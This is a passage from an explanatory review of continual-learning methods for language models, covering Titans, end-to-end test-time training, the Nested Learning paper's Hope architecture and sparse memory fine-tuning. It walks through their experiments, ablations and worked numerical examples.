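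To find out which parts of the memory mattered, Behrouz and colleagues removed them one at a time. The neural memory on its own, without attention, scored 92.7 per cent on the long-context test. It scored 87.1 without momentum, 85.6 without the forgetting gate, and 85.3 with a single table of weights instead of a deeper network. Deeper memories made better predictions at every length but took longer to train. The memory on its own trained slightly more slowly than Mamba 2.

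*Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, reports that the original Titans results were hard to reproduce because the code was unpublished and several design choices were loosely specified. Behrouz and colleagues had written that they intended to release their code soon and were working on larger models.

### Training on the next token

Sun and several co-authors returned to the problem in 2025 with *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues), which drops the key-value loss. After release, the model keeps training as it did before, by predicting the next token and taking gradient steps on the error. If a novel keeps mentioning an invented village, for example, the model gives the name a low probability at first, and each mention trains it to expect the name more.

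Researchers had tried this long before under the name dynamic evaluation, with modest gains. Tandon and colleagues blame a mismatch in how developers prepare the model. Ordinary training finds weights that predict well as they stand, whereas a model that will keep training needs weights that predict well after further gradient steps. Their remedy is meta-learning, in which training before release rehearses the training that will happen in use:

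1. Take a training text and treat it as though a user had just supplied it. Starting from weights W_0, the model predicts each token in the first batch, and the program records the losses.
2. The program takes a gradient step on that batch, then moves on to the next batch with the updated weights, until the text ends.
3. It averages all the recorded losses. If the weights update after every token, this average is L(W_0; X) = (1/T) Σ ℓ_t(W_{t−1}), where T is the length of the text X.
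4. It adjusts W_0 to reduce the average over many texts.

The loss on each token uses the weights from before the model trained on that token, so the model gets no credit for repeating what it has just seen. Tandon and colleagues tested the effect on a transformer with its attention layers removed, which could see only the current token. Plain dynamic evaluation improved it only slightly, while meta-learned starting weights brought it almost level with a transformer that had full attention.

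A single token gives an erratic gradient, and updating after each one is slow, so the full-size system updates after every 1,000 tokens. Between updates, it relies on attention over a sliding window of the last 8,000 tokens. The system changes only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and only in the last quarter of the network. In a model with 24 layers, updating one or three limited how much the model could benefit from long texts, while updating twelve did no better than updating six. To limit forgetting, Tandon and colleagues gave each updated block a second feed-forward layer that stays frozen and holds knowledge from pretraining.

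Their largest model had three billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens, several times more than the largest models in the two earlier papers. They pretrained it on 8,000-token passages of web text, then fine-tuned it on books of up to 128,000 tokens. They compared it with six other designs, including a full-attention transformer, Mamba 2 and a key-value form of test-time training.

As texts got longer, the recurrent designs fell further behind full attention, while the new method kept the same small advantage over it. The new method also predicted better than full attention at every position, but most of the advantage came from the early tokens and was already there before the first gradient step. Tandon and colleagues suggest that their starting weights only have to suit the next 1,000 tokens, whereas a frozen model's weights have to suit everything that might come later. Part of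 the gain therefore comes from specialised starting weights rather than from memory of the text.

The absolute differences are small. In models with 760 million weights reading 8,000 tokens, the loss was 2.805 with end-to-end training, 2.818 with key-value training and 2.827 with ordinary attention. End-to-end training thus reduced perplexity by about 2 per cent compared with ordinary attention. The same modified architecture without any updates had a loss of 2.825, so almost all of this gain comes from the training method rather than the extra layers.

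The method read a 128,000-token text 2.7 times as fast as full attention on the same graphics chip, because the computation per token does not grow with the length of the text. Training before release was 1.2 times as fast as full attention at 128,000 tokens but 3.4 times slower at 8,000, the length developers use for most pretraining. Tandon and colleagues call this slower training a significant limitation. They think developers could start from an existing transformer and use the slower procedure only for the last stage of training, but they have not tried it.

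### How much detail the weights keep

In the same study, Tandon and colleagues gave their three-billion-weight models needle-in-a-haystack tests. The table shows the share of hidden pass keys that each design found. The last row, calculated from the set-up, is the share of the text that fits in a window of 8,000 tokens.

| Design | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
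| Full attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Sliding window only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Key-value test-time training | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| End-to-end test-time training | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Share of text inside the window | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

End-to-end training did no better than the sliding window alone, and both scores closely follow the share of the text that the window covers. The simplest explanation is that the model found a pass key when it was still in the window and almost never recovered one from its updated weights. Tandon and colleagues accept this as a consequence of compression, which discards details that seem irrelevant, such as a pass key unrelated to the novel around it. They wanted the weights to capture what helps with prediction, as a student may remember the ideas of a lecture but not its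 first word.

That is a reasonable aim for a model of a novel's style, but Patel's editing job needs both kinds of memory. An editor has to develop a feel for the audience, which compression might preserve. The editor also has to remember instructions the user may give only once, such as never putting a certain sponsor's name in a clip's title. A next-token loss gives such an instruction very little weight among thousands of other tokens.

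These results are hard to reconcile with those for Titans. Tandon and colleagues say Titans is built similarly to the key-value method in the table, but their version of that method found 43 per cent of pass keys at 16,000 tokens, while Titans found 98 per cent. Their version lacks the Titans forgetting gate and momentum, and the two groups trained models of different sizes on different data. The missing parts are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because removing either one from Titans lowered its score by only five to seven points in its own long-context test. Running both designs with the same data and attention window would show whether the neural memory or something else in the Titans set-up recovers the details.

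### What happens when the text ends

Each of the three designs starts every text from the same weights. Sun and colleagues share W_0 across all sequences, and only the later weights differ between sequences. In *Titans*, Behrouz and colleagues write the memory's state as a starting state M_0 plus the effects of the current sequence. Tandon and colleagues left documents of fewer than 8,000 tokens out of their pretraining data, because packing several into one sequence would have required resetting the changing weights between documents, which slowed training.

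A model might spend an hour adapting to a user's report, updating its weights by gradient descent, and then start the next report without those updates. Such a method fails the first of the five tests set out earlier, as in-context learning does.

Sun and colleagues proved that the resemblance is exact in one case. If a layer's memory is a single table of weights that starts at zero, the step size is 1/2 and every gradient is computed at the starting weights, the layer's output is identical to that of linear attention, a simplified form of attention that omits one normalising step. In the single-weight example, a step size of 0.5 moves M from 0 to 2, which is the key multiplied by the value, and linear attention stores the same product. One can therefore describe the same arithmetic as a model attending to its context or as a model training on it.

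*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) builds a general theory on this kind of equivalence. It defines in-context learning as what happens whenever a system has several nested levels of learning. A transformer does it by storing keys and values, and modern recurrent models do it by adjusting parameters at a lower level. Under this definition, test-time training is a form of in-context learning, and the model loses what it learned when the context is gone. Three of the paper's four authors also wrote *Titans*, which had already called its neural memory a "meta in-context learner".

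The reset is arguably a choice made for convenience, since the mathematics doesn't require it and a program could save the final weights and load them at the start of the next session. Tandon and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that "humans do not constantly reset their minds". They describe earlier work in which a robot kept training on video from its workstation and improved much more when the researchers did not reset it. Another group extended the idea to labelling objects in video. In both cases, though, each frame closely resembles the one before, so recent learning is nearly always relevant. Conversations vary far more, and a lesson from one may be useless or harmful in the next.

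Without the reset, each user would need a separate copy of the weights that change, which number 88 million in the 760-million-weight version of the end-to-end method. The model would also make far more updates than its training prepared it for. Meta-learning optimized W_0 to work well through about 128 updates, one for each 1,000-token batch in a 128,000-token book. A human editor who read 50,000 words every working day would read roughly eight million tokens in six months, which would take the model about 8,000 updates. The end-to-end experiments do not show whether the weights would still be useful, or even stable, after that many updates.

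Catastrophic forgetting would also return. The frozen second layer in the end-to-end design protects what the model knew before release, but not what it learned from a user afterward. Gradient steps in April would change the same weights as those in March and, as in the single-weight example, could erase part of what the model learned then. The Titans forgetting gate has a related problem because it was designed for a single long text. If α averaged 0.001 per token, a stored association would lose half its strength in about 700 tokens and almost all of it within 10,000. Keeping α at zero would prevent this, but new associations would then accumulate in a memory of fixed size.

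The model would also train on everything in the session, including its own output. In the end-to-end design, once the model has written 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on them. Tandon and colleagues checked the effect by having their model continue books for 8,000 tokens and scoring the text with another language model. By that measure, the text was slightly more predictable than text from the full-attention model. They also read about 20 samples and found them reasonable. Resetting the weights after each session limits the damage from a bad draft. If the updates persisted, the model would permanently keep what it learned from its own mistakes and from anything a malicious user typed.

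Test-time training does well on Patel's second test in one respect, because it needs no prepared data. But if Patel tells the model that a clip is dull, a next-token loss trains the model to predict remarks like that one, which is not the same as training it to make better clips. In all three designs, the outer training rewards the model for predicting the rest of the same text, usually a web page or a book. Developers could in principle use long records of real work instead, in which a correction on Monday should change the draft on Thursday, so that the outer training finds starting weights that make good use of corrections. This would need many such records, and none of the three groups trained on any.

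Some of these problems would disappear if the session never ended. Because the compute per token stays constant, a provider could treat six months of work as one text and never reset the weights. The model would still need to keep what it learned in March while learning from April's text. Behrouz and colleagues try to solve this problem in *Nested Learning* with a model called Hope, which includes a modified version of the Titans memory and updates different parts of the network at different speeds.

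## Does updating parts of a model at different speeds stop it forgetting?

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues try to protect what a model has already learned by updating its weights at different speeds. Some weights change every few hundred tokens and adapt quickly, while others change rarely, so what they store should last longer.

The idea comes partly from an analogy with the brain, though only experiments can show whether it works. Behrouz and colleagues compare a released language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. A healthy brain begins to stabilise new memories soon after learning, and later replays and reorganises them, often during sleep. Neuroscientists associate fast brain waves (gamma, 30 to 150 cycles per second) mainly with the senses, and slower ones (delta and theta, 0.5 to 8 cycles per second) with consolidating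 memories. Behrouz and colleagues imitate only the early stage of consolidation, not the later replay, which they consider at least as important.

### Learning problems inside learning problems

*Nested Learning* describes a model as a set of learning problems, each with its own objective, data stream and parameters updated by gradient steps. In Titans, for example, the neural memory's training on each text is nested inside the outer training on the whole pretraining corpus.

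Behrouz and colleagues rank these problems by update frequency, the number of times the parameters change per step of data. A released transformer has only two speeds. Attention adapts at every token, because it adds each new key and value to its store. The feed-forward layers, which hold knowledge from pretraining, never change. The information attention stores never reaches these layers, so it is lost when the context ends. On this view, the line between training and use is a design choice, and developers could add intermediate speeds and let knowledge pass from the faster parts to the slower ones.

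The same description covers optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Most use momentum, a running total of past gradients, which Behrouz and colleagues regard as a small memory. At the usual setting, the last six or seven gradients supply about half of the total, and the last 43 or so supply about 99 per cent. If a developer trains a model on French and then on contracts for thousands of steps, the momentum ends up reflecting only the contracts and holds no information about which weight changes would damage the model's French. Behrouz and colleagues therefore attribute some forgetting to the optimiser's short memory rather than to a lack of room in the network.

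Behrouz and colleagues tested a longer memory in an optimiser called M3, which keeps a second running total that it updates only once every fixed number of steps. On ImageNet-21K, a collection of 11 million labelled images, small models of 24 and 86 million weights reached a lower training and test loss with M3 than with two widely used optimisers, AdamW and Muon. M3 was slower than Muon when training language models, and the researchers warn that its overhead may make it hard to use on larger networks. The image test used a single dataset, so it measured how well models learn with M3, not whether they keep old skills.

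### The continuum memory system

In an ordinary transformer, each attention layer passes its output to one feed-forward block. The continuum memory system replaces that block with a chain of several:

y = F_k(… F_2(F_1(x)))

Here x is the attention layer's output for one token, F_1 to F_k are feed-forward blocks, and y goes on to the next layer. Each block has a chunk size C, the number of tokens between its updates. As the model reads, it computes the gradient of its loss, usually the error in predicting the next token, with respect to the block's weights θ. It changes those weights only when the token count i reaches a multiple of C:

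θ_new = θ_old − η Σ ∇L(θ_old; x_t), summed over the last C tokens, if i is a multiple of C

θ_new = θ_old, otherwise

η is the block's learning rate, and each block can have its own. A chain with one block that never updates is an ordinary transformer.

Suppose the chain has three blocks with chunk sizes of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, and the model reads 8,192 tokens in a session. The blocks update 16 times, 4 times and once, respectively. The user describes a client's taste in the first 512 tokens and then turns to other work. The table shows how that passage affects each block.

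| Tokens between updates | Updates in 8,192 tokens | Passage's share of the tokens behind the first update | Later updates that could overwrite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 16 | all | 15 |
| 2,048 | 4 | one quarter | 3 |
| 8,192 | 1 | one sixteenth | 0 |

The fast block learns the client's taste immediately and at full strength, but the rest of the session can erase it. The slow block keeps what it learns until at least the 16,384th token, but it learns nothing before the 8,192nd, and by then the client's taste is a small part of a sum made up mostly of other work.

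Behrouz and colleagues argue that the system can be fast in practice because it changes only the blocks due for an update, a small share of the weights at any time. A block's weights also stay fixed within a chunk, so the hardware can process the chunk's tokens in parallel. However, their estimate counts only the weights that change. The update rule sums a gradient for every token, so the model still has to compute gradients for a slow block that will not change for thousands of tokens.

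### How lost knowledge might survive

When new text overwrites knowledge in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it. Behrouz and colleagues say the knowledge can then return to the fast block, because the outer training sets the starting states of all the blocks together. They describe this as a loop through time that makes important knowledge hard to forget.

Behrouz and colleagues describe one version of the system in which the blocks run side by side and the model combines their outputs. An example with two weights shows how updating at different speeds could protect against forgetting. Let the output be a + b, where a is a fast weight and b a slow one. Both start at 1, so the model has learned to answer 2. A new text now pairs the same input with the answer 0. The squared error is (a + b)², and with a step size of 0.25 each token halves the output by changing a. After four tokens,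 a is −0.875 and the output is 0.125, so the model has almost entirely lost the old answer. But b is still 1, so if the model returns a to its starting value of 1, it answers 2 again.

The slow weight, b, eventually changes too. The gradients over the four tokens add up to 7.5 (4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5). If b has a step size of 0.02, it moves from 1 to 0.85. Resetting a then gives an output of 1.85, so the model has kept most of its old knowledge.

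In this example, the model recovers the old answer only because the fast weight returns to its starting value. Until then, the fast weight cancels the slow one, and the model gives the wrong answer even though half of the old knowledge is intact. One version of the continuum memory system resets each faster block to a starting state when the chunk of the next slower block ends, and the slower block learns that starting state.

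The reset also discards most of what the model has just learned. If the new answer was a user's correction, the model should answer 0, but it answers 1.85. A larger step size for b would keep more of the correction and less of the old answer. Different speeds let a designer choose how much of each to keep, but a next-token loss still doesn't distinguish a correction from a passing remark.

Even the slow block in this example would update often over the length of a job. An editor might read eight million tokens in six months, during which the block, with its chunk size of 8,192, would change almost a thousand times. Adding five more blocks, each updating a quarter as often as the one before, would make the slowest one update about every 8.4 million tokens, so it would hold nothing from the job until the six months were over. In any schedule, weights that update less often keep a lesson longer,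 but the lesson also takes longer to reach them.

### Hope's self-modifying memory

Hope combines a continuum memory system with a modified version of Titans. In Titans, the memory's contents change as the model reads, but the tables that compute each token's key and value, and the rules that set the learning rate and the forgetting rate, stay as pretraining left them. A word therefore starts out with the same key in every text, even if the text uses the word in an unusual sense. In Hope, small memories that also learn from the text produce the keys, values, learning rates and forgetting rates. For each token, the model works as follows:

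1. It computes a query with a fixed table and reads the main memory with it.
2. Four other memories produce the token's key k, its value v, a learning rate η and a retention rate α, which sets how much of each memory to keep.
3. Each memory, including the main one, applies itself to v to produce its own target. In Titans, v itself was the target.
4. Each memory takes a gradient step towards its target, and the model uses the updated memories for later tokens.

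Hope also changes the gradient step. Behrouz and colleagues point out that neighbouring tokens in a text are closely related, whereas ordinary gradient descent suits independent examples. Their version, delta gradient descent, first shrinks what the memory already returns for the current key and then writes the new material. Hope keeps the memories that generate these quantities fixed within each chunk and updates them at the end, so that the hardware can process many tokens at once.

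This memory is smaller than the continuum memory system and has a more complex learning rule. Hope runs the small memory first, then passes its output through the chain of feed-forward blocks. The Hope-Attention variant keeps the chain but replaces the self-modifying memory with ordinary attention.

Memories that set their own learning rules can become unstable. *VisionHOPE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds an image-recognition model around a simplified form of Hope's memory, in which each memory is a single table, and shows that every update multiplies all the memories by the same factor. If each memory is a single weight, the key is 1, the retention rate is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5, that factor is 0.5v − 0.1, where v is the token's value. The memories shrink to 0.4 times their size if v is 1 and grow to 1.9 times their size if v is 4. Because one of the memories produces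 v, a token with a value of 4 would have a value of 7.6 after one update and about 28 after two.

Peng and colleagues found that the unrestricted rule made their image model unstable. They capped the learning rate so that no update could amplify the memories, and proved that the cap works for their design. The resulting model was competitive on standard tests of image classification, object detection and segmentation. Hope's own memories are two-layer networks, which do not follow this simple formula, so the same problem may not arise with text. *VisionHOPE* has no continuum memory system, and its memories learn within a single image, so it shows that self-modifying memory can be useful but does not test whether it prevents forgetting.

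### Adding speeds to Llama 3

The experiments on forgetting used Hope-Attention. Behrouz and colleagues started with two pretrained versions of Meta's Llama 3, with about eight billion and three billion weights, and used their feed-forward blocks as the starting state of the blocks in the chain. They then trained the converted models on another 15 billion tokens. A developer would have to do this once for each model before releasing it.

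In class-incremental learning, a model learns some categories, then further ones, and finally has to choose among all of them. Behrouz and colleagues used three sets of short texts:

- CLINC has requests to a digital assistant, with 150 possible intentions in ten areas such as travel and banking.
- Banking has customer questions of 77 kinds, for example how to reset a card's PIN.
- DBpedia has summaries of Wikipedia articles on 70 kinds of subject, of which the researchers sampled 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing.

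Hope-Attention was more accurate than three alternatives on all three sets. One was the same Llama 3 model with the same 15 billion extra tokens but ordinary feed-forward layers, which had to learn the categories from its context. The others were EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights, and InCA, which combines in-context learning with an external learner.

The comparison with the unconverted Llama 3 is the most informative, because both models had the same extra training and differed only in how fast their blocks were updated. Beating EWC is less informative, because EWC had helped little in most of the tests by Ning and colleagues, and O-LoRA, which did better in those tests, was not included in the comparison. As in the earlier benchmarks, the examples came with correct labels.

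The test closest to learning one thing after another used two languages. Behrouz and colleagues gave the models material on Manchu, a nearly extinct language of north-eastern China, and Kalamang, which fewer than 200 people speak in western New Guinea. The models then translated phrases into English, either after learning only one language or after learning both in sequence. The score, chrF, measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a correct one.

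With one language at a time, every version of Hope-Attention did about as well as the unconverted model or better. With two in sequence, the unconverted model's scores fell sharply, to little more than its scores from pretraining alone. Versions of Hope-Attention with one, two and three extra levels of memory did progressively better, and the version with three almost matched the unconverted model's scores on each language separately.

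This is the best evidence in *Nested Learning* that updating at several speeds helps a model keep what it learned earlier. Results improved steadily with each added level, which makes it less likely that an unrelated change to the model caused them. However, the unconverted model's weights were frozen, so it did not forget Manchu by overwriting it. Either the Manchu material no longer fitted in its context window, or the model failed to use it once the second language followed. The experiment therefore shows that Hope-Attention handles a long and varied context better, but not that it can keep changing its weights without damaging older skills. It also tested only two languages, a short sequence compared with what a model would have to learn in a job.

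Behrouz and colleagues also varied the number of levels and their schedules in tests on long documents. LongHealth consists of multiple-choice questions about invented patient records of 5,100 to 6,800 words. QASPER contains questions about full research papers on language processing. In the third test, a model must extract several items scattered through a long text. Every version of Hope-Attention beat both the unconverted model and DuoAttention, a method that makes attention more efficient on long texts, and versions with more levels did better.

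The effect of the schedule is harder to interpret. Behrouz and colleagues prefer the setting labelled 2K for the slowest block to the one labelled 512, because it is much more efficient and scores almost as well. The efficiency makes sense if the labels give the number of tokens between updates, since the block would then update less often at 2K. But they also say that updating the slowest block more often lowers performance by weakening long-term memory. On that reading of the labels, 2K should have scored better than 512, not slightly worse. The experiment shows that the schedule matters, but it does not give a reliable rule for choosing one.

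The Hope experiments leave out an obvious rival, Cartridges, which trains a compact memory of a document in advance. The paper acknowledges that Cartridges has beaten DuoAttention and sometimes ordinary in-context learning, but excludes it because Hope uses more memory and the two methods use computation so differently that a fair comparison would need a separate, carefully controlled experiment. Without that experiment, it is unclear whether updating weights at several speeds works better than preparing such a memory for each document.

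### Hope trained from scratch

Behrouz and colleagues trained the full Hope design, with its self-modifying memory, only from random weights and only at much smaller sizes than the Llama models. The larger version had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. It averaged 58.04 per cent on eight benchmarks of language and common-sense reasoning, compared with 56.82 for Titans, 54.46 for a hybrid of attention and a recurrent layer, and 53.38 for a transformer. On Wikipedia text, Hope's perplexity was 14.39, compared with 15.60 for Titans and 17.92 for the transformer.

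With 760 million weights and 30 billion training tokens, Hope averaged 52.28, Titans 51.68 and the transformer 50.11. Hope's lead over the transformer was about 2 points at this size and almost 5 in the larger models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger models also had more training data. These tests show that the design makes a good small language model, but they do not measure forgetting, because every model trained on one fixed mixture of data and then answered questions.

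When Behrouz and colleagues removed Hope's continuum memory system, the blocks that update at different speeds, perplexity rose from 12.24 to 13.04 and average accuracy on the reasoning tests fell from 58.1 to 57.3 per cent. Performance on these ordinary language tasks dropped further when they instead kept part of the self-modifying memory fixed, the table that computes the values. Perplexity then rose to 13.90 and accuracy fell to 55.1 per cent.

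Hope did much worse on tests that require exact recall. Behrouz and colleagues trained models, including a version of Hope-Attention, from scratch on about 50 billion tokens and tested whether they could find strings hidden in long texts. The table gives their scores out of 100 on texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Task | Transformer | Hope-Attention | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a pass key | 79.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
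| Find a number | 94.2 | 94.4 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Find a long random identifier | 40.8 | 42.4 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| Find the line for the right key among several | 61.4 | 60.8 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| Answer several queries about hidden items | 29.8 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 14.2 |
| Find every value stored under one key | 21.5 | 24.8 | 8.2 | 11.4 |

Hope beat Titans on every task except the pass keys, where both scored perfectly. It beat the transformer only on the pass keys, probably in part because that transformer was weak. A larger one trained by Tandon and colleagues found nearly all the pass keys in much longer texts. On the other tasks, Hope-Attention and the transformer, which kept full attention, were well ahead of Hope and Titans, which compressed the text into a memory. Hope-Attention and the transformer mostly scored within a point or two of each other, so adding update speeds to the feed-forward blocks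 did little for exact recall.

Hope also trailed the transformer on shorter texts. On FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents about medical devices, the transformer scored 67.3 and Hope 41.9. On questions about web pages, the transformer scored 71.4 and Hope 65.9. On both tests, Hope scored higher than Titans and the other designs without attention.

Hope's best long-text result came on BABILong, which tests models on facts scattered through very long documents. Fine-tuned versions of Titans, Hope and another small recurrent model performed about equally up to a million tokens. Beyond that, the other two got worse quickly, while Hope still performed well at ten million. GPT-4 and the other large models, again without fine-tuning on the benchmark, failed between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that all the small models, including Hope, can do much worse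 without fine-tuning. They explain that fine-tuning adjusts the slow weights so that the fast ones keep the right information.

That explanation limits how far the result applies to learning on the job. Fine-tuning on BABILong teaches a model what kind of question will follow, so it can discard almost all of the text it reads. An assistant can't tell in advance which of a client's remarks will matter months later.

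Hope had one clear advantage over the transformer that is unrelated to storing text. It scored 100 per cent on all the artificial tasks that required tracking a changing state, such as whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones, while the transformer scored 0 on several of them. A memory that changes at every step can keep a running result, whereas a transformer must work out the answer in a fixed number of layers.

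### Persistence and independent tests

The full paper reports that Hope reduced forgetting on the tasks tested, but that the problem is "not 'solved' in general". Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), was more optimistic, presenting the approach as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues consider forgetting a natural consequence of compression, since a network of limited size has to give up some of what it holds to make room for more. Updating weights at different speeds can change what the network gives up and when, but it adds capacity only to the extent that the extra blocks add weights.

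None of the main experiments saves the updated weights from one session and loads them in the next. The language test ran in context, and each retrieval test used a single long text. *Nested Learning* proposes making knowledge last by passing it to levels that update more slowly, and Hope has such levels. These experiments don't test whether the contents of those levels would help in a different conversation a week later, or whether the model would keep its original abilities after a thousand updates.

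Outside researchers would find the Hope results hard to investigate with the original models, because *HOPE*, an unofficial reproduction on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, states that no official code or weights exist. The reproduction combines the self-modifying memory with feed-forward blocks that update every one, two or four chunks, but it has only 30.6 million weights, about a fortieth as many as the largest Hope model. Its published recipe takes about seven hours on one graphics processor. It is useful for checking that the mechanism runs, but far too small to check the results on Llama 3.

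Another volunteer, kmccleary3301, published *Nested Learning Reproduction*, which includes code with automated tests of the update rules. Its stable default setting blocks gradients from flowing back through the updates that the model makes while reading. As a result, the outer training cannot fully prepare the model for those updates. Such preparation is what made test-time training work well for Tandon and colleagues. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a full-scale replication of the language or forgetting results.

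## Can new facts be stored in a few memory slots without disturbing the rest?

Behrouz and colleagues try to limit forgetting by controlling when weights change. Another approach is to restrict each update to a few weights. An ordinary feed-forward layer uses all its weights for every token. If a layer instead stored its knowledge in a large table and used only a few entries at a time, a developer could rewrite the entries for one fact without changing the others.

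In October 2025, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tested this idea in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* by teaching a small language model 1,000 facts one after another. They used a table called a memory layer, which came from earlier work at Meta, where most of them worked.

### A table in place of a feed-forward layer

An ordinary feed-forward layer already resembles a table. As *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) points out, one can write it as

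FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Here x is the list of numbers that represents a token, K and V are tables of weights, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of K is a key, and the layer computes how well the token matches it. The corresponding row of V is the key's value, which the layer adds to the output in proportion to the match. The layer compares each token with every key, and many values can contribute at once.

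A memory layer has far more keys and values, but each token reads only the few slots (pairs of a key and a value) whose keys match it best. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced an efficient version, and Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, enlarged it about a hundredfold. For each token, the layer works as follows:

1. It turns the token into a query.
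2. It compares the query with the keys and picks the k best matches.
3. It converts the match scores of those k slots into shares that add up to 1.
4. It adds up the values of those slots in proportion to their shares, then scales the result according to the token itself.

Suppose k is 2 and the best two slots have match scores of 2 and 1. Softmax, the usual way to convert scores into shares, gives them 0.73 and 0.27. If the first slot holds the value 10 and the second holds 0, the layer returns 7.3 before the scaling. In a real layer, each value is a list of about a thousand numbers. The other slots contribute nothing to the output, so their gradient for this token is exactly zero.

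Attention computes its keys and values from the text, but those of a memory layer are weights, so they persist after the session.

Comparing each query with a million keys would be slow. The layer instead splits the query in half and compares each half with its own list of 1,024 half-keys. Each pair of half-keys, one from each list, corresponds to a slot, so 2,048 comparisons are enough to search about a million slots.

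Berges and colleagues replaced feed-forward layers with memory layers in models with 134 million to eight billion weights. The largest gains were on factual questions. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a model with 1.3 billion weights had an F1 score of 32.6. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. A memory table of one million slots raised the score to 42.9, and one of 64 million slots raised it to 62.1. Llama 2 7B, which used ten times as much computation and twice as many training tokens, scored 64.0. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, the table of 64 million slots raised accuracy only from 72.7 to 77.3 per cent. In the models with eight billion weights, the table improved the score on one programming test and slightly lowered it on another.

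The model still needed ordinary layers. Three memory layers sharing one table did better than one, but six did worse. Memory layers also require little arithmetic but a lot of fetching from the chip's memory, which neither graphics processors nor their software were designed for. Berges and colleagues wrote their own code to make the fetching fast enough and said that the layers still needed considerable engineering before they would be ready for large-scale production. They hoped that updating only a few slots might lead to less forgetting and to continual learning. Lin and colleagues, including Berges and Oğuz, pursued that idea.

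### Choosing which slots to change

A model can still forget when each token reads only a few slots, because the thousands of tokens in a batch together read a large number of them. Some of those slots help with grammar or the general subject, and the model needs them for other text too. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot that the new text had read, the model forgot a good deal.

They needed a way to find the slots specific to the new text, and borrowed one from document search. In an article about sailing, the word "the" appears far more often than "spinnaker", but "the" appears in every article, so "spinnaker" is a better clue to the subject. Search engines express this with a score called TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency). Lin and colleagues applied it to slots instead of words:

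score(i) = (c_i / C) × ln((B + 1) / (b_i + 1))

Here c_i is the number of times the new batch read slot i, and C is the batch's total number of reads. B is the number of background batches of ordinary text, and b_i is how many of them read slot i at least once. The first factor is large for a slot that the new text uses heavily, and the second is large for a slot that ordinary text rarely uses.

The table works through two invented slots, with 10,000 reads in the new batch and 1,000 background batches.

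| | Reads in the new batch | Background batches that read it | First factor | Second factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot A | 40 | 9 | 0.004 | 4.61 | 0.018 |
| Slot B | 200 | 999 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

The model read slot B five times as often as slot A while processing the new text, but B scores about 900 times lower because the model also reads it on nearly all ordinary text. Training would update A and leave B unchanged.

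Sparse memory fine-tuning then has four steps:

1. Before any new learning, run 1,000 batches of web text through the model and record how many of them read each slot.
2. For each new batch, count the reads and compute every slot's score.
3. Select the t slots with the highest scores.
4. Take a gradient step that changes only the values in those slots. The keys, the other slots and the rest of the model stay fixed, although every slot the text reads still contributes to the model's predictions.

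The method scores each batch separately, so unlike O-LoRA, it doesn't need task boundaries. But with the keys fixed, the model can use a new fact only if a later question makes it read some of the slots that the training text changed.

### Learning a thousand facts in sequence

Lin and colleagues pretrained a model of 1.3 billion weights in which a memory layer replaced the 12th of 22 feed-forward layers. The memory layer held about a billion numbers in a table of one million slots, each with 1,024 numbers. For each token, the model read 128 slots, or about 131,000 numbers, instead of using the roughly 50 million weights of a feed-forward layer. They compared it with an ordinary model pretrained on the same data and updated by either full fine-tuning or a LoRA adapter.

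One experiment imitated a model that learns from very little data, such as a single message stating a user's preference. The researchers expected training on so little, and such narrow, data to cause severe forgetting. They rewrote 1,000 TriviaQA questions as statements and trained the model on one fact at a time, filling each batch of 64 sequences with paraphrases of the same statement. Each step updated 500 slots.

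After this training, the models did worse on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions. F1 dropped by 89 per cent with full fine-tuning and 71 per cent with LoRA, but by only 11 per cent with sparse memory fine-tuning. The sparsely updated model learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two, and it kept more of its performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

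The experiment shows a large difference between the methods, but in a model that could answer few NaturalQuestions questions to begin with. The ordinary model's F1 appears to have been about 0.14 before the new training, since runs with very small learning rates left it at that score. An 89 per cent drop takes that below 0.02, and a 71 per cent drop takes it to about 0.04. The model with the table started somewhat higher because it had retained more from pretraining.

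For the second task, which used documents, Lin and colleagues took 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and split the Wikipedia pages that answer them into 1,824 chunks of about a paragraph each. The model trained on one chunk at a time, taking a gradient step on a batch of rewritten versions that the researchers generated with a method called Active Reading. Each step updated 10,000 slots, because a paragraph holds more information than a single fact. Full fine-tuning and LoRA matched the sparse method on the questions this time, probably because the rewritten documents were more varied than paraphrases of one sentence, but they still caused much more forgetting.

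If each chunk in the document test led to one step, the run made about 18 million updates to a table of one million slots, an average of 18 per slot. The method therefore cannot depend on giving each fact its own slots. It probably works because the updates avoid the slots that the model relies on for ordinary text.

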